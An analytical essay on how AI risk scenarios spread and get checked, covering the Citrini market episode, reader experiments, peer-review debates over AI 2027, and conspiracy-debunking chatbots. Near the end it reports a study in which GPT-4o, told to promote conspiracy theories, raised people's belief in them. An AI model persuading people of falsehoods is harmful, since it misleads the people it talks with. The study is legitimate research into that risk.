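A scenario about the economy may have had a faster effect. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay of about 7,000 words written with Alap Shah as a fictional memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. Companies sack people, spend the savings on more AI, and sack more people. Those who lose good salaries stop spending and can't pay their mortgages.

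On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, software companies 3.82% and IBM 13.15%, as Edwards (2026) reported in *With his tariff plan in tatters...*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The essay was only one possible cause of the sell-off. The US Supreme Court had just ruled against President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded with a confusing series of new ones. Investors were also nervous about a recent AI tool from Anthropic, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The essay came out while American markets were closed, so traders reacted to all this news at once. Software stocks fell much further than the market as a whole, which fits fear of AI better than fear of tariffs on goods. But other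 worries about AI could also explain that drop, and the Financial Times thought that stocks were expensive and investors had been looking for an excuse to sell.

The essay described itself as a "scenario, not a prediction", but that may have made little difference to traders. Even traders who don't believe a story can sell because of it if they expect other people to sell.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says made thousands of Americans panic although announcers had told them it was a play. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, so the appealing story of gullible listeners may itself have kept spreading after it was refuted.

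Within days, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a detailed rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He expected businesses to adopt AI gradually, as they had earlier technologies. If they tried to replace office workers very quickly, he argued, demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

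Flight also argued that the scenario makes sense only if wages collapse and the owners of AI spend none of their profits. A smaller fall in demand can happen under much weaker conditions. Suppose workers spend $90 of every $100 they receive, while owners spend or invest $70. Each $100 that moves from wages to profits then lowers spending by $20, at least at first.

"Demolishes" is therefore too strong a word for what Flight did. Job figures from early 2026 are evidence against the claim that software jobs are already collapsing, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028. His point about the price of computing is more useful because it applies to any scenario in which AI replaces workers almost overnight. It is a reason to expect delay, though computing could become cheaper as companies build more capacity.

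Some commentators looked for a middle position. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky mentioned the *Engels' pause*, a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. Workers could lose ground during such a pause without any crash, so refuting the crash scenario wouldn't show that AI is good for them.

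Flight needed only days, while titotal needed weeks. Flight is a professional analyst, and statistics on jobs and AI use already existed. But the market had still fallen by the time his report came out.

### Experiments on readers

Nobody can observe what would have happened that Monday without the essay, but researchers can measure the effects of different messages by randomly assigning people to read them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in total, run between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses in advance.

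One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing quality would be consistent. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

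| Effect of reading about existential risk | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and if none were true, three or four would still be expected to look significant by chance.

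The headlines made people see AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, whereas distraction from present harms would have lowered them. The exception was in Study 2, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this difference narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

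People in all groups, including those shown a few headlines about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The experiments measured opinions right after participants had read for a few minutes. They can't show whether a newspaper that runs a story about extinction leaves out one about biased hiring software, or whether a parliament spends its time differently. No participant read a whole scenario, either. If absorption in a story persuades people, nine minutes of a well-made video might affect them more than five headlines.

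Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public engagement. They attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and being unable to connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which gives them practical experience of persuasion but also an interest in recommending it. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people care more about immediate harms. It also suggests that frightening takeover stories affect the general public less than either their authors or their critics tend to assume.

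### Do these stories work as ideology?

Some critics think the stories do more harm than a survey can detect. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that the claim of existential risk works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the power of a few technology companies. He follows Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the industry. El Louadi claims three consequences:

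- Governments spend attention and money on regulating systems that don't exist.
- Large companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and so escape competition and privacy law.
- The public accepts present harms as the price of avoiding a future disaster.

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the third claim, since people who had read about extinction were no less concerned about present harms overall. Their experiments don't test the first two claims, which are about governments and companies. El Louadi calls all three consequences "observable" but gives no measurements of them. Researchers could test for the second by checking whether regulators are more lenient with the companies that warn most prominently about extinction.

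The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for the ideology charge. If talk of catastrophe mainly served big AI companies, we might expect them to welcome laws meant to prevent one. But OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Defenders of the charge can answer that companies like such talk without wanting the laws. That would explain OpenAI's position, but it also makes the charge harder to test, because both supporting a law and opposing it would then be consistent with the charge.

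Who benefits from a story also doesn't determine whether it is true. El Louadi does offer evidence about AI itself, saying that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in sixty years. That evidence needs updating, because Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company had fully automated its research.

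A more modest version of the charge is easier to defend, namely that stories that are easy to tell may get more attention than they deserve, without anyone intending it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interviewed scholar says that books on superintelligence contain "wonderful stories", which make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Fewer people tell stories about slow, dull dangers. This is one expert's opinion, and counting how often newspapers cover each danger would be a way to check it.

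Critics who want less talk of catastrophe also have to show that the risk is safe to ignore. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such stories fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so calling extinction hypothetical isn't enough.

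### Unpaid reviewers

Most of the people who checked *AI 2027* did so without being asked by a journal or government. titotal worked in his spare time, and Peter Johnson posted his criticism of the timelines model on Reddit. Steve Newman examined the forecast of what happens after AI starts to do AI research, which titotal hadn't covered. Newman pointed out that this forecast requires research to go about 250 times faster. But if even 1% of the work can't be sped up, research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster.

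Popularity influences which scenarios volunteers choose to check. titotal wrote that he had been happy to dismiss *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, until he saw it spreading, including in a YouTube video with millions of views. Volunteers may therefore never carefully check a scenario with few readers, and they critique a popular one after most of its audience has moved on.

Volunteers can also check only what an author reveals. Mowshowitz remarked that anyone who examined most claims about AI as strictly as titotal examined this model would soon find that somebody had made up the numbers. The AI Futures Project published its code, and critics found a bug in it. An author who publishes only a story avoids that risk. If readers punish mistakes more than vagueness, careful authors will learn to show less of their work.

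The project offered some rewards for criticism, but the $500 it paid titotal comes to $5 an hour if he worked, say, 100 hours. It also invited sceptics to bet and confirmed two bets in the first weeks. In one, the programmer Diego Basch gets $100 if AI doesn't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and pays $100 if it does. Bets reward people for being right about the result, but they don't pay anyone to find out why a model is wrong.

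### Cowen and Mowshowitz on peer review

Tyler Cowen, who had said for years that talk of AI doom needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling", saw the errors titotal found in *AI 2027* as vindication. Mowshowitz called this absurd. He considers traditional peer review completely broken, and in his view titotal's critique was itself peer review and showed that the system had worked.

A journal might well have rejected the timelines model, but it is less clear that its referees would have found the bug, because referees rarely run an author's code. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review...* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers of the *British Medical Journal*, who mentioned two on average. titotal spent weeks on the work, far more time than a journal could expect from an unpaid referee.

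Another advantage of Cowen's proposal is that a referee reads a paper before the public does. *AI 2027* went to over a hundred people for comment before publication, but the bug survived. The project team corrected it later, and readers of the project's blog could learn about the correction, but most people who watched a video about the scenario probably never did.

The two systems can be combined. The project could have paid two or three hostile reviewers to run the code before publication, then published it for everyone else to attack. This would have delayed the scenario by some weeks. The team might have minded the delay because the scenario forecast the next two years, but a journal would have taken much longer.

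Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Neel Nanda also disagreed about the title of titotal's article, which called the models "bad". Nanda defended it because many people read only the title. Mowshowitz thought it was meant to lower the scenario's status and didn't suit such a careful article. Both could be right. A reader who sees only the word "bad" learns the verdict but not the reasons, just as a viewer may remember "2027" and nothing about the model behind it.

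### Acting on a flawed model

Readers still have to decide what to do after a critic has found errors. titotal preferred plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that doing nothing is also a bet. It argues that most people react too little to AI, and that overreacting and underreacting do different amounts of harm. Someone who saves less for a few years or delays having children because of a false alarm loses something but can usually recover, while someone who ignores a true warning may lose the chance to prepare.

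Simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Let p be the probability that advanced AI arrives soon, C the cost of preparing for nothing, and L the loss from failing to prepare when it does arrive. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

Suppose L is nine times C. Then preparing makes sense at any probability above 10%, so correcting the timelines model, which cut its estimate from about 55% to about 30%, wouldn't change the decision. If L and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the correction reverses the decision. Whether the bug matters to a reader therefore depends on how large they think L is relative to C.

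The argument's weak point is that L and C are also guesses, and preparing may not prevent the loss. Someone who drops out of university to work on AI safety might find that the work made no difference. A reader who thinks the model is worthless can still use the arithmetic, but has to get p from another source.

The argument is less clear for government policy, according to the article. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years should perhaps join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in thirty years should spend a decade becoming an expert. Dividing effort between the two could produce poor results in both cases, so there may be no plan robust to the uncertainty. False alarms can also damage campaigners' credibility, so that people ignore the next warning. Unlike a student, who mostly suffers alone for a wrong guess, a government imposes the consequences on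 everyone.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

Another response is to ignore arguments that we can't check. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory about planets nearly hitting the Earth. Alexander found Velikovsky convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, whatever he had read last would convince him, so he should ignore all of it and trust the experts. The title refers to *learned helplessness*, the psychological term for when animals or people stop trying to escape something unpleasant after many failures.

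Refusing to update on a convincing argument is sensible when good and bad arguments are equally convincing. Suppose a reader gives a takeover scenario a 10% chance. If a skilled writer could convince that reader 90% of the time whether or not the scenario is realistic, being convinced is no evidence, and the reader should stay at 10%. An engineer who also starts at 10%, but would be convinced by 90% of realistic scenarios and only 30% of unrealistic ones, should move to 25% after being convinced.

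A reader who ignores new arguments until experts have examined them will also ignore true warnings. In most fields this does little harm, because experts will examine a new argument and the reader can adopt their conclusion later. Experts' estimates of AI risk, however, differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so there is no single conclusion to adopt. A reader can follow the policy by trusting either the worried experts or the sceptical forecasters. Waiting for the two groups to agree amounts to acting as if the risk were low, which is what the sceptics recommend.

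Alexander wrote that he trusted his own reasoning in most cases and applied the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He later helped write *AI 2027*, so he evidently didn't think people should ignore every long argument about AI.

Readers who can't check the argument may still be able to check how the author treats criticism, including whether the author published the calculations, admitted errors and changed the forecast afterwards. The AI Futures Project did all three. That is a reason to think its authors are honest, but they could still be wrong about the year.

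### Chatbots that debunk and chatbots that persuade

AI systems might serve as the patient expert that ordinary readers lack. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo aimed at changing their mind. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

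The chatbot answered each believer's particular evidence in minutes, which Brandolini's law suggests nobody has time to do. But evidence on the moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 already existed, unlike evidence on whether a company will relax its checks in 2028.

Language models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version gave very similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

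True claims therefore had an advantage in these conversations only when somebody required accuracy. That requirement might help less with AI scenarios. The doubtful part of a scenario is what will happen next, so an author can build a misleading story entirely from accurate facts and open possibilities. This is a guess, because no experiment of this kind seems to have used an AI takeover scenario.

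Writers on both sides already use generative AI. Messinger drafted parts of the retrospective on the 80,000 Hours videos with language models and warned that some mistakes might remain. *Fortune*, which published Lichtenberg's article on the Citadel rebuttal, said its journalists had used generative AI for research and that an editor had checked the facts. Neither example shows whether the tools help storytellers or checkers more.

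AI would lower the ratio of checking time to writing time only if it sped up checking more than writing. Suppose a scenario takes four hours to write and 400 hours to check, a ratio of 100 to 1. If AI cuts the writing to four minutes and the checking to 40 hours, the ratio rises to 600 to 1. A larger speedup for checking is plausible for errors in published code, like the bug in the timelines model, because a language model could look for them line by line. It is much less plausible for experimental work, like the ten months Moriarty's team spent trying to photograph a diamond surface.

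A reader could also ask a chatbot whether a takeover scenario is realistic. But the chatbot is a product of the industry the scenario is about, so the reader would have to decide how far to trust the company that trained it.
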